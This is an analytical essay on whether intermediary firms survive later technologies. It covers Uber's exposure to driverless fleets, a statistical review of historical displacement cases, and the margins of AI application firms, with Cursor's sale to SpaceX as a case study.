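Uber's network is valuable because drivers go where the passengers are and passengers go where the drivers are. A rival needs both at once, which is hard. A company with enough money can put driverless cars on the street instead of recruiting drivers, but it still has to find passengers.

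Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has shown that it can find riders through its own app. It opened its service to the public in San Francisco, and the data firm YipitData estimated that by April 2025 it had 27 per cent of ride-hailing within the area it served there. Waymo was then giving about 250,000 paid rides a week, and Fortune reported that the figure was more than half a million by November 2026. That is still tiny next to Uber's worldwide total of roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week in late 2025, but Waymo's share in San Francisco is better evidence of what happens once driverless cars are plentiful in a city.

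Elsewhere, Waymo has used Uber to find passengers. From 2023, people in Phoenix could book Waymo's cars through either company's app. In Austin and Atlanta, where the service opened in 2025, passengers had to book through Uber, which also managed the cars' cleaning and maintenance. For Dallas, Waymo chose its own app and hired the car-rental company Avis to look after the fleet. The Dallas arrangement is a warning for Uber because it shows that Waymo can hire another company to maintain its cars and still deal with passengers directly.

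Whether Uber is worth its fee to a fleet owner depends on how busy it can keep the cars. To use invented figures, a driverless car might cost $150 a day to own, plus $3 for each ride, and charge an average fare of $15. If Uber fills it with 20 rides a day and keeps 20 per cent of each fare, the owner has $9 left from each ride and makes $30 a day. With its own app, the owner has $12 left from each ride, so it makes $18 a day with 14 rides, the same $30 with 15, and $42 with 16. Uber is therefore most useful when a fleet first enters a city, and the owner can leave once enough passengers have installed the owner's app.

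Uneven demand gives Uber a more lasting role. A fleet large enough for Friday night would have many cars sitting idle on Tuesday morning. Uber can serve the steady demand with driverless cars and the peaks with human drivers, who bring their own cars. But the fleet owner could fill its cars from its own app first and offer Uber only the idle ones, which would leave Uber with the least valuable hours.

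Human drivers are also useful where driverless cars can't go. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. A car that has to avoid the freeway may be too slow for a passenger going to an airport, while an Uber driver can still take the direct route.

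Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, also reported by Fortune, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, so the ban doesn't mean the technology is unsafe overall. But a regulator can stop every Waymo car from using a road on the same day, which it can't easily do with thousands of separate drivers. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one, according to Carscoops.

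The number of companies with good driverless cars may matter more to Uber in the long run than any single restriction. If Waymo stays far ahead, it can pay Uber less each time their contract comes up for renewal, much as the airlines did with travel agents. If ten companies have similar cars, passengers won't want ten apps, and each fleet will need help finding customers, as independent hotels do. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have both launched services in their own apps, which suggests that large companies would rather not share customers.

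Uber gave up developing its own self-driving technology when it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. It has since tried to secure several suppliers. In July 2025 it announced a plan to put at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's driving system on its network over six years, and that October it said it would work with the chipmaker Nvidia towards a fleet of 100,000 vehicles, starting in 2027. It also has agreements with WeRide, Baidu and the British company Wayve. These deals protect Uber only if its partners' cars are nearly as good as Waymo's.

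## How often intermediaries are displaced and which ones survive

According to premise 1, firms that replaced a profession have "often" lost their place to the next technology. To test this, we have to count the firms that survived as well as those that were displaced. Typesetting shops, photofinishers and Chegg lost their positions, while ADP grew and Booking and Uber still hold theirs.

### Why dead firms are easier to find

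The popular story that only one American carriage maker became a car company is doubtful. The entrepreneur Blank writes in *Blind to Disruption* that the United States had more than 4,000 carriage and wagon makers in the early twentieth century, and that only Studebaker made the change. But the family behind the Eckhart Carriage Company founded Auburn, which made cars until the 1930s, and Blank's post also describes Fisher Body, which two brothers from a carriage firm started and General Motors later bought. The starting total varies too. DisCo Project's *Of Buggy Whips, Telephones and Disruption* uses some 13,000 companies, perhaps because it includes suppliers.

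Writers find examples of displaced intermediaries by starting with a firm's dramatic end and working backwards. They rarely include a payroll company that is still running payrolls, because it makes a dull story. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. A collection of only displaced firms can't show how often intermediaries are displaced.

Failed predictions of displacement are easy to forget as well. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers that stayed with 2.5-inch drives would lose to makers of 1.8-inch ones. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. He turned out to be right, and nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more.

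That example comes from *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), in which King and Baatartogtokh checked 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used in two books. Experts on each industry told them that the established firms had floundered in 48 cases (62 per cent) but not in the other 29. Credit scoring, for example, helped business lenders do their existing work, and department stores coexisted with catalogue sales.

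Even 62 per cent is probably too high for a typical firm facing a new technology. Christensen and Raynor chose the cases to illustrate their theory, and *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the study, acknowledges that such a sample favours the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) adds that "floundering" is a weak test, because the theory is about firms that don't recover. Baatartogtokh replied that a company with several businesses can lose one market and survive in another. Fujifilm lost its film market but grew in others.

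### A rule and four more cases

To reduce the temptation to pick convenient cases, we can set a rule with three parts:

- A firm, or a group of similar firms, used a new technology to do or arrange skilled work, and earned a margin on it.
- A later technology gave its customers a way to do without it.
- Ordinary customers in at least some places had been able to use that later technology for three years by the end of 2026.

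A firm counts as displaced if it lost its position, even if the company survived. The count excludes Wang because it sold machines, Stack Overflow because it earned no margin between the people asking and the people answering, and Fotomat because it took its customers from slower photo counters rather than from a profession. Four cases from other trades meet the criteria, two of them only loosely.

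Encyclopaedia Britannica used to sell its sets door to door for $1,500 or more. Microsoft's Encarta, a CD-ROM encyclopaedia launched in 1993, soon cost less than $100 and didn't need a salesperson. Britannica disbanded its American door-to-door sales force in 1996. Wikipedia launched in 2001 and was free. By January 2009 it got about 97 per cent of American visits to online encyclopaedias, while Encarta got little more than 1 per cent. That March, Microsoft announced that it would close Encarta. This is a loose example of a firm replacing a profession and then being displaced, because Encarta mostly replaced salespeople and was itself a publisher's product.

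TomTom and Garmin sold navigation devices that gave any motorist the kind of route knowledge that taxi and delivery drivers build up over years. In October 2009 Google announced free spoken directions for Android phones. TomTom's shares fell about 21 per cent that day and Garmin's about 16 per cent. Both companies later lost most of their car navigation business. TomTom's revenue fell from about €1.7 billion in 2008 to €574 million in 2024, while Garmin's rose from $3.5 billion to $6.3 billion because it also made sports watches and equipment for boats and aircraft.

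Charles Schwab became a discount stockbroker in 1975, when American regulators ended fixed commissions on share trades. Traditional brokers gave advice and charged high commissions, while Schwab only took orders and used computers, and later the web, to process them cheaply. Robinhood opened its commission-free trading app to the public in 2015. Schwab cut its own commission on online share trades to zero in October 2019 and kept growing. By the end of 2024 it held more than $10 trillion of customers' assets.

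Stock-photo agencies license existing pictures to customers who might otherwise have hired a photographer, and pay the photographer a share. Image generators became available to the public in 2022. Getty Images, which started in 1995 and became one of the largest agencies, filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October 2026 with about $1.46 billion of debt. *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the plan would cancel all existing shares and give full ownership to the Getty family and affiliates of the investment firm Koch Equity Development. A court will consider the plan on 14 December.

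Getty's revenue has fallen only slightly, although the company looks like a clear casualty of AI. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $229.1 million, 2.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). Adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was 27 per cent of revenue. But two of the company's debts, $539.9 million at 11.25 per cent and $264.7 million at 14 per cent, cost about $98 million a year in interest, or about two-fifths of a year's adjusted profit at the second-quarter rate.

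Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, also puts debt and legal bills first, and adds that AI eroded margins. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) gives AI-made pictures more weight, attributing the collapse of Getty's planned merger with its rival Shutterstock to them and to heavy debt. But the merger's more immediate problem was a regulatory obstacle in Britain, after which Getty called off the $3.7 billion deal, as Ray (2026) reports in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*.

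The large agencies still hold their position for now, though AI does seem to be hurting part of the business. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said that sales were weak at iStock, its cheaper online library, but growing among large companies. Management also told investors that generative AI was affecting how Getty wins customers through search, according to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) promises no effect on operations, though the company has an interest in saying so. Shutterstock (2026) was still reporting results as a listed company in November and now describes part of what it sells as "GenAI solutions".

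### What eleven cases can establish

The years in the table run from when the business started to when the later technology reached ordinary customers. Several dates are approximate. An asterisk marks a case that only loosely fits the first part of the rule.

| Work replaced | Intermediary | Next technology | Years between | Result by late 2026 | Lost its position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositors | Typesetting services (1886) | Desktop publishing (1985) | 99 | Mostly gone | Yes |
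| Photographers' darkroom work | Photofinishers (1888) | Digital cameras (about 2000) | 112 | Mostly gone | Yes |
| Payroll clerks | ADP (1949) | Personal computer (1977) | 28 | Thriving | No |
| Clerks with calculators* | Time-sharing firms (1965) | Personal computer (1977) | 12 | Gone or absorbed | Yes |
| Stockbrokers | Charles Schwab (1975) | Commission-free apps (2015) | 40 | Thriving | No |
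| Encyclopaedia salespeople* | Encarta (1993) | Wikipedia (2001) | 8 | Gone | Yes |
| Photographers hired for a job | Getty Images (1995) | Image generators (2022) | 27 | Bankrupt, sales slightly down | Not so far |
| Travel agents | Expedia and Booking (1996) | AI assistants (2022) | 26 | Thriving | Not so far |
| Drivers' route knowledge* | TomTom and Garmin (1998) | Free phone navigation (2009) | 11 | TomTom shrunk, Garmin thriving elsewhere | Yes |
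| Taxi drivers | Uber (2010) | Driverless taxis (2020) | 10 | Thriving | Not so far |
| Private tutors* | Chegg (2010) | ChatGPT (2022) | 12 | Shrunk | Yes |

Six of the eleven lost their position, which is 55 per cent. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved that figure a long way. A Wilson interval is a standard way to work out how far. If *p* is the share observed in *n* cases, the interval runs between the two values of

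(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For six out of eleven, it runs from 28 to 79 per cent. Displacement could therefore be the fate of about one such firm in four or of nearly four in five. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side would take more than ninety cases.

The choice of cases affects the result as much as chance does. Uber barely qualifies, because most of its customers live in cities without driverless taxis. Without it, six of the remaining ten firms lost their position, with an interval of 31 to 83 per cent. If Uber, the online travel agencies and Getty all eventually lose theirs, the count will be nine out of eleven. All four loosely fitting cases are firms that lost their position, perhaps because people are readier to stretch a definition for a firm with a dramatic ending. Without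 those four, the count drops to two out of seven, with an interval of 8 to 64 per cent.

Typesetting services also survived phototypesetting before desktop publishing displaced them, and Schwab survived online trading. A count of every new technology these firms faced would include more survivals.

The Wilson formula assumes that cases are independent and drawn at random. Most cases in the table are there because somebody had already written about them, so they aren't a random sample. They also aren't independent, since generative AI is the next technology in three rows and the personal computer underlies three more. The 77 cases that King and Baatartogtokh checked give a narrower interval, 51 to 72 per cent, but a larger sample doesn't remove the bias in how Christensen and Raynor chose the cases.

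A better test would start with a complete list made before the outcome was known, such as every business service in an old economic census. Researchers would identify the trades that fit the definition, follow all of them, and compare their firms with other firms of the same age. Without that comparison, the evidence for premise 1 is that second displacement has happened several times in unrelated trades. These cases are enough reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't show that second displacement is the usual outcome.

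### Are the cycles getting shorter?

If the time between technologies is shrinking, today's intermediaries have less time than the typesetters had. Frank Romano's history of typesetting in WhatTheyThink seems to show such a shrinkage. By his dates, machine typesetting lasted 90 years (1886 to 1976), phototypesetting 40 (1950 to about 1990) and laser imagesetting 30 (1978 to 2008).

These periods overlap, so their lengths add up to 160 years, although only 122 passed between 1886 and 2008. Their start and end dates are also imprecise. In Editor & Publisher's *Saving the story of print, one Linotype at a time* (2025), Romano put the Linotype's period at 80 years. The Museum of Printing's *History of Phototypesetting* (2019), a note on one of his lectures, puts phototypesetting's at 50, but his book on the subject covers roughly 1945 to 1985, or about 40 years, according to Walden's *Book review*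 (2020).

The lengths get shorter whichever of these dates are used, but three unrelated numbers would fall in descending order by chance one time in six. The pattern did not continue with the technologies that followed, since direct-to-plate printing and desktop publishing are still in use after 35 and 41 years.

A technology's lifespan is also a poor guide to a firm's. Linotype, the machine maker, existed in various corporate forms for 127 years, according to RIT's *Professor chronicles 127 years of printing history*. Romano has also interviewed Bob Wislocky, whose typesetting business survived for 90 years through metal type, photographic type and digital printing.

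The gap between a business's start and the arrival of the next technology also shrinks across the eleven cases, from about a century for the two oldest trades to 10 or 12 years for Uber and Chegg. Much of this follows from the rule for including cases. A business that started in 2010 qualifies only if the next technology arrived by 2023, so its gap can't be longer than 13 years. A 2010 business that won't face its next technology until 2050 isn't in the table yet. There were also short gaps earlier, as time-sharing firms had 12 years before the personal computer, the same as Chegg had before ChatGPT.

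### What the survivors had

Comparing two similar firms that faced the same technology is more informative than listing what survivors had in common. Schwab and TD Ameritrade, both large discount brokers, cut their commissions to zero in the same week of October 2019. Schwab expected to lose 3 to 4 per cent of its revenue and TD Ameritrade 15 to 16 per cent. Schwab earned most of its money from interest on customers' cash and fees on their investments, which free trading didn't reduce. Its shares fell about 10 per cent on the day it announced the cut, and TD Ameritrade's fell about 26 per cent. The following month Schwab agreed to buy TD Ameritrade for about $26 billion.

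ADP's knowledge of payroll tax similarly protected it from the personal computer. But firms can't easily tell beforehand which asset will stay scarce. Every navigation device needed digital road maps, and these seemed scarce when TomTom paid about €2.9 billion in 2008 for Tele Atlas, one of the two main suppliers. Google had been licensing Tele Atlas's maps, but in 2009 it began replacing them in the United States with its own.

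Sometimes the asset just takes longer to become cheap. Waldman recalls in *Maryland Comp A Survival Story* that typesetters of complicated books still prospered while desktop publishing was ruining those who set advertisements. By the mid-1990s, the book specialists were failing too.

An intermediary can keep customers by taking legal responsibility for the result, even when the work is cheap, as happened with payroll taxes. Payroll companies commonly promise to pay the penalties their mistakes cause, and Getty offers to protect customers if a picture they license infringes somebody's rights. The intermediary loses this advantage when a newcomer accepts the same responsibility. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over what their AI tools produce.

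Some intermediaries are safer because customers and suppliers each come for the other. A rival to Booking, for example, has to attract both travellers and hotels. Chegg lost this protection once a chatbot could do its experts' work. The same could happen to Uber if driverless cars replace its drivers, and to iStock if customers are happy with generated pictures.

Controlling supply also protects a firm. Linotype owned typefaces that typesetting shops had to buy, and it outlasted them. Getty has similar protection in news and sports photography, because an image generator can make a picture of two people shaking hands in an office but can't record last night's match. British regulators thought Getty's merger with Shutterstock threatened competition in news content, and Getty abandoned it rather than sell Shutterstock's editorial business, according to Law360's *Getty Abandons Shutterstock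 Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate*. The regulators' concern suggests that few other companies can supply such pictures. But controlling supply gives little protection once customers stop wanting the product, as happened to Kodak, which made much of the world's film, and Britannica, which owned its encyclopaedia.

The evidence is weakest for the advice firms hear most often, which is to adopt the next technology early. Some cases support it. Schwab offered all its customers online trades for $29.95 in 1998, even though this undercut its own higher commissions, and Studebaker began making electric cars in 1902. But other early adopters did less well. E*Trade, which was online before Schwab, sold itself to Morgan Stanley in 2020. Typesetters who bought PostScript equipment gained perhaps ten or fifteen years. Chegg announced an AI tutor within months of ChatGPT's release.

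The management scholar Jerker Denrell explains why early adoption can look better than it is. In an article by Stanford GSB (2004), he says people tend to call the same kind of decision visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't, although chance plays a large part in how firms perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 firms adopt a new technology early, and 10 grow large while 90 fail. Another 100 wait, and 40 survive at a modest size. Anyone who studied only the large survivors would find that they had all moved early, even though the firms that waited were four times as likely to survive.

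Some firms can't adopt the next technology. In 30 of the 77 cases that King and Baatartogtokh checked, the experts doubted that the established firms could have responded. American law schools, for example, would have risked their accreditation by moving too much of their teaching online. Post offices had little control over their prices and labour practices, and lacked the skills to compete with AOL in email.

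## What AI application firms earn, and the case of Cursor

Schwab could stop charging commissions because it earned most of its money in other ways. Many AI application firms have no comparable source of other income. They pay a model maker every time a customer uses the product, and the same model maker may sell a rival product. Cursor, a tool for writing software, grew extremely fast under these conditions, and in August 2026 its owners sold it to SpaceX for $60 billion in stock.

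### Where the subscription money goes

When a programmer asks an AI coding tool to fix a bug, the tool finds the files that seem relevant, adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model through an API. The model returns new code. The tool may then run tests and, if they fail, send the code back with the error message. A tool for lawyers works in much the same way, with different data and different checks. Because the model maker charges by the amount of text, a bug that takes several attempts can cost the application firm many times as much as an easy one. Many customers pay a fixed subscription instead of these fees.

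Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, divided by revenue. If a customer pays $20 a month and the model fees come to $15, the firm keeps $5, a gross margin of 25 per cent. If the fees come to $24.60, it loses $4.60, and the margin is minus 23 per cent. The firm must still pay for salaries, advertising and product development out of what is left.

Ordinary software costs very little to supply to one more customer, so growth usually makes a software company more profitable. But when an AI application firm doubles its customers, its model fees roughly double too, and at a margin of minus 23 per cent, so does its loss.

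When a firm charges a fixed subscription, its margin depends heavily on the few people who use the product most. Suppose ten subscribers pay $20 each. Nine cost the firm $8 each, while the tenth leaves the tool running all day and costs $120. The total cost is $192, leaving a margin of 4 per cent. If one of the nine starts working like the tenth, the cost rises to $304 and the margin falls to minus 52 per cent. The firm can limit usage or charge for it by the amount used, but it may lose the customers who like the product most.

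Cheaper models don't necessarily lower an application firm's costs, because products tend to use the models more. If the price of processing text halves but each customer's usage triples, a $15 cost per customer rises to $22.50.

The venture capital firm Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing AI companies. The ten growing fastest had an average gross margin of about 25 per cent, and the other ten averaged about 60 per cent. 祝 gives 25 per cent as the average for all 20 and compares it with about 70 per cent for mature cloud software. Low margins are partly a choice, since a firm can give usage away to win customers and raise its prices later. Whether it can raise them depends on what competitors charge.

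### How a supplier can undercut its customer

The hardest competitor for an application firm is a model maker, because its costs are lower. If the application firm sells its product for $20 and pays the model maker $15 for usage, it keeps $5. If that usage costs the model maker $6 in computing (an invented figure), the model maker can sell a similar product for $20 and keep $14.

The model maker can then cut its price to $15. The application firm would have to match that price and earn nothing, while the model maker would keep $9 from each customer, the same amount it would have earned by supplying the application firm. Apart from the cost of selling and support, the model maker therefore loses nothing by taking the customer itself.

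At a price below $15, the model maker earns less from a direct customer than from supplying the firm, so it needs another reason to go that low. *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, a blog post by Ding, suggests one. A firm that resells a model has the relationship with the users and can move them to a cheaper model as soon as a competing model maker cuts its prices. A model maker may accept a lower profit now to avoid that risk.

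The model maker can also squeeze the application firm by raising its fee. If the fee rises from $15 to $18, the application firm keeps only $2 of its $20. A higher fee is less of a threat when several companies make good models, because the firm can switch. But switching doesn't solve the first problem, since the new supplier may also sell a cheap product of its own. Customers may also not accept a worse model.

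### Why the headline figures mislead

Gross margins depend on what a company counts as a direct cost. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reports that some start-ups record part of their model costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their total loss. Perplexity, an AI search company, had a published margin of about 60 per cent in 2024. That figure left out about $33 million of computing costs, mostly for free and trial users, which the company had recorded as research and development. With those costs included, the margin was reportedly negative.

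Start-ups often publish run-rate revenue instead of actual annual revenue. A company that takes in $10 million in March has a run rate of $120 million, although it may have earned far less over the past year and may not keep its customers for the next one. One investor described companies that had multiplied their best day's sales by 365, or had added up annual subscriptions paid in a single month and multiplied the total by 12.

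Even an honest run rate means less for an AI application than for older business software. The same investor said that typical business software keeps about 95 per cent of its paying customers from one month to the next, and that AI products keep far fewer. Wu Xiankun, the founder of Kuse, compares run rate to the total value of goods sold through an online shop. If a firm takes in $20 and pays $15 of it to a model maker, the full $20 counts towards its run rate.

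Cursor's figures show how much the two measures can differ. The run rates up to February 2026 come from Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*, the next one comes from The Information, and the estimate for May comes from the research firm Sacra.

| Date | Cursor's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 million |
| October 2024 | $48 million |
| January 2025 | $100 million |
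| April 2025 | $300 million |
| June 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $4 billion |

Cursor's actual revenue in the financial year to January 2026 was about $770 million, up from $32 million the year before, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (roughly, "How the AI-coding upstart Cursor got here"). That is less than 40% of the $2 billion run rate Cursor had reached a month later, but the two figures are compatible. If the run rate rose steadily between the dates in the table, revenue for the same twelve months would be roughly $650 million, so $770 million is plausible for a company growing that quickly.

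### Cursor and Anthropic

Michael Truell and three classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022 and launched the product in March 2023. Cursor was a modified version of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and relied on AI models from other companies. Anysphere's contribution was to fit the two together well, so that programmers could ask for changes without leaving the editor and choose whichever model worked best for them.

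Both individuals and companies use Cursor. Anthropic, its main supplier, says that software engineers at more than 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use it. Sacra estimates that about 60 per cent of Cursor's revenue now comes from large companies.

Cursor also became an important customer for Anthropic, though probably less important than one widely repeated figure suggests. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile (Goel and Rollet, 2026), reports an employee's claim that Cursor had at one point in its early days supplied 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic has put its run-rate revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, when Cursor's was $100 million. To supply 40 per cent of that, Cursor would have had to spend four times what it was taking in. The employee may have been thinking of a narrower measure, such as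 Anthropic's revenue from coding products.

In February 2025 Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, which can read a company's code, change it and run tests. Before the release, Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's leaders that it was more a research effort than a major commercial product, according to a person familiar with the talks whom Goel and Rollet quote. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* says that Claude Code's run rate overtook Cursor's in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Cursor's was about $2 billion.

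Cursor's executives had another reason to worry. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a competing coding tool, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it.

The threat became more serious when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Cursor's staff tried it over the holidays and found that programmers could describe a feature and get it back finished, without needing to check every line. QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, describes the meeting that followed on 5 January, where the slides were titled "War Time". If programmers stop reading code line by line, a good program for reading and editing it is worth less to them, however little Cursor pays to use the model.

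This looks like the start of a second displacement, in which a new product removes the need for the old one. The growth of OpenAI's Codex, which Sacra says had a run rate of $1 billion in January 2026, suggests that programmers wanted this kind of tool regardless of who made it. Anthropic's position as Cursor's supplier also mattered, because it could price its own product knowing exactly what Cursor had to pay. After the January meeting, Cursor's staff analyzed at length what Claude Code and Codex cost.

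But Cursor's customers did not leave in large numbers. Some developers announced online that they were cancelling, yet the company's run rate quadrupled between November 2025 and May 2026. Most of the evidence that Cursor was in trouble came from its costs.

### Composer and the margin

Cursor's gross margin was minus 23 per cent in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information. With the model costs of free users included, it was about minus 31 per cent, 祝 reports. At those margins, a $20 subscription costs Cursor $24.60 or about $26.20 to provide.

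Large customers were already more profitable than individuals. According to devtake's summary of an April 2026 TechCrunch report, the margin was positive on sales to companies and negative on sales to individual developers. This is probably because companies often buy subscriptions for people who rarely use them, while someone who pays a fixed fee personally has good reason to make full use of the subscription.

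Cursor had about $1 billion in cash in 2025, Newcomer reported, and was spending it slowly, so it was in no danger of running out. But it risked depending on investors for years to pay for usage that mostly enriched its suppliers.

Cursor responded with Composer, its own family of coding models. The first came out around October 2025, and at the later "War Time" meeting Truell told staff that building a model was now urgent. Cursor based Composer on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on coding. With such a model, Cursor pays for computing but not a model maker's markup on each use.

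Cursor says that more than 85 per cent of the work in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is its own, but it is unclear what this percentage measures. If it is a share of the computing used in training, Kimi could still be essential, because Cursor would have had to spend far more to reach the same quality without it.

A cheaper model can change the margin quickly. In the $24.60 example, suppose Cursor moves half of each customer's usage to Composer, where it costs a third as much. The cost of that half falls from $12.30 to $4.10, the total falls to $16.40, and the margin rises from minus 23 to plus 18 per cent. Cursor's actual gross margin improved less, to slightly above zero by April 2026, which Sacra attributes to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models.

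Gross margin leaves out most of the cost of this solution, though, because companies usually count training a model as research. Cursor could therefore show a better gross margin while spending heavily to achieve it. Training a model to compete with Anthropic's would also take far more chips than Cursor had.

### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had the chips. In February 2026 it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. On 21 April SpaceX and Cursor announced that they would train models together and that SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion.

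Even without buying Cursor, SpaceX would have owed it a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion for services if SpaceX had ended the agreement, or if Cursor had ended it because SpaceX had seriously broken it. These terms are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors. Goel and Rollet describe the $8.5 billion as free computing power, but under the filing it was a fee, payable in cash once SpaceX's shares were trading.

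SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor days later, as Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor's shareholders received SpaceX shares instead of cash, and Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX.

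Whether the price looks reasonable or absurd depends on which revenue figure it is compared with. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, written for the data company PitchBook in April, Granda (2026) calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's run rate of $2 billion. It was 15 times the run rate in May, and about 78 times the $770 million of revenue in the last financial year.

In its filing, SpaceX gave two reasons besides sales for wanting Cursor: the data that programmers create as they request code, reject it and ask for corrections, and a way to get its own models in front of them. Musk has said that Grok improved after training on a lot of Cursor's data. In Teece's terms, the data and the access to programmers are complementary assets. SpaceX had computing power and a model but few business customers, much as EMI had a scanner but no service network. Cursor had the customers but needed more computing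 power.

Granda doubts the deal is good for SpaceX and reads it as an admission that xAI was far behind. Cursor was popular partly because it let people use any company's model, and Granda expected a purchase by SpaceX to push it towards Grok and drive some users away. Cursor (2026) promises customers better models at a lower cost. Both could happen, because a cheaper Grok would attract some programmers while others would still want Anthropic's models.

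It is too early to tell how well the purchase has worked. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor among the causes. But SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last seven weeks of the quarter, when Cursor's revenue would have been about $530 million at May's run rate. SpaceX also earns a lot from renting out computers, and one of its biggest customers is Anthropic, which agreed in May to pay it $1.25 billion a month.

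### A company that ended and owners who gained

Cursor is an example of premise 4, which says that most application firms will not last as independent firms. It is weaker support for the reasoning behind the premise, because customers still needed Cursor when it was sold, and it was growing faster than almost any other company. It gave up its independence because the next stage of competition required more computing power than it could easily afford.

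Cursor may have had an alternative to selling. Before the SpaceX deal, it was in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. Ali Partovi, an early investor, told Goel and Rollet that Truell was the kind of founder who prefers to stay independent. Ding infers from the sale that the founders considered what it would take to build a $100 billion company alone and decided against it. That is a guess about their motives, but it is consistent with the company's costs.

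In *Musk Chases the Smart AI Money in $60 Billion Deal*, the columnist Olson (2026) argues that the deal shows how little rapid growth helps a company that sells AI services. This is true of Cursor's margin, since more customers brought more model fees. But growth also gave Cursor the data and the large customers that SpaceX wanted, and without it the owners might never have received such an offer.

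Chegg is still an independent company, and the stock market values it at about $74 million. When Cursor gave up its independence, its owners received shares worth about 800 times that amount. A count of surviving firms would class Chegg as a success and Cursor as a failure, but their shareholders would say the opposite.

Even late investors made large gains. Investors valued Cursor at less than $3 billion at the start of 2025 and at $29.3 billion that November. Someone who invested at the November price roughly doubled their money on paper in nine months. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital had invested earlier and gained much more.

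Other application firms can't count on a similar offer. SpaceX was unusually short of what Cursor had, and it could pay with newly issued shares. Anthropic and OpenAI already had successful coding products, so neither had as much reason to pay $60 billion for another. A firm in Cursor's position needs a rich buyer that is behind in its field, and there may be only one or two at any time.

How much Cursor's owners gained also depends on what SpaceX's shares are worth. According to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*, they received about 389 million shares, or one for roughly every $154 of Cursor's value. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a note on the purchase, estimates the fair value of a share at $62, which would make the owners' shares worth about $24 billion. Owners who sell at the market price can ignore that estimate, but those who keep their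 shares have exchanged a stake in an application firm for one in a company that makes models, rents out computers and launches rockets.

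## Whether AI application firms will last

Few AI application firms can expect an offer like SpaceX's for Cursor, so most will last only if customers keep paying. According to premise 3, these firms depend on a scarcity that the next technology will end, and according to premise 4, most won't survive as independent firms.

### Jasper and the features that models absorb

Jasper, a writing tool for marketers, launched in 2021. It relied mainly on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was awkward to use because it continued whatever text it received. To get an advertisement, a user had to write an opening that an advertisement would naturally follow. Jasper wrote the opening for marketers, who filled in a form with the product's name and a tone of voice and got back several versions of the advertisement to choose from.

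Investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion in October 2022. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and followed instructions written in ordinary sentences. Jasper cut jobs in July 2023. That September it replaced its chief executive, and The Information reported that it had lowered the internal value of its shares by 20 per cent. It then focused on the marketing departments of large companies, which pay for help keeping their writing consistent with a brand.

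This is good evidence for premise 3. Jasper sold a way to get useful text out of a model that was difficult to use. The next model was easier to use, so most people who wanted a paragraph of advertising copy could ask for one themselves. OpenAI could therefore compete with Jasper without raising its fees or restricting its access.

But better models also make new products possible. Cursor earned almost nothing in 2023 and grew quickly once models could write usable code. An application firm can therefore survive the loss of old features, but each time its supplier releases a better model, it has to find new ones that customers will pay for.

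### Suppliers that also sell applications

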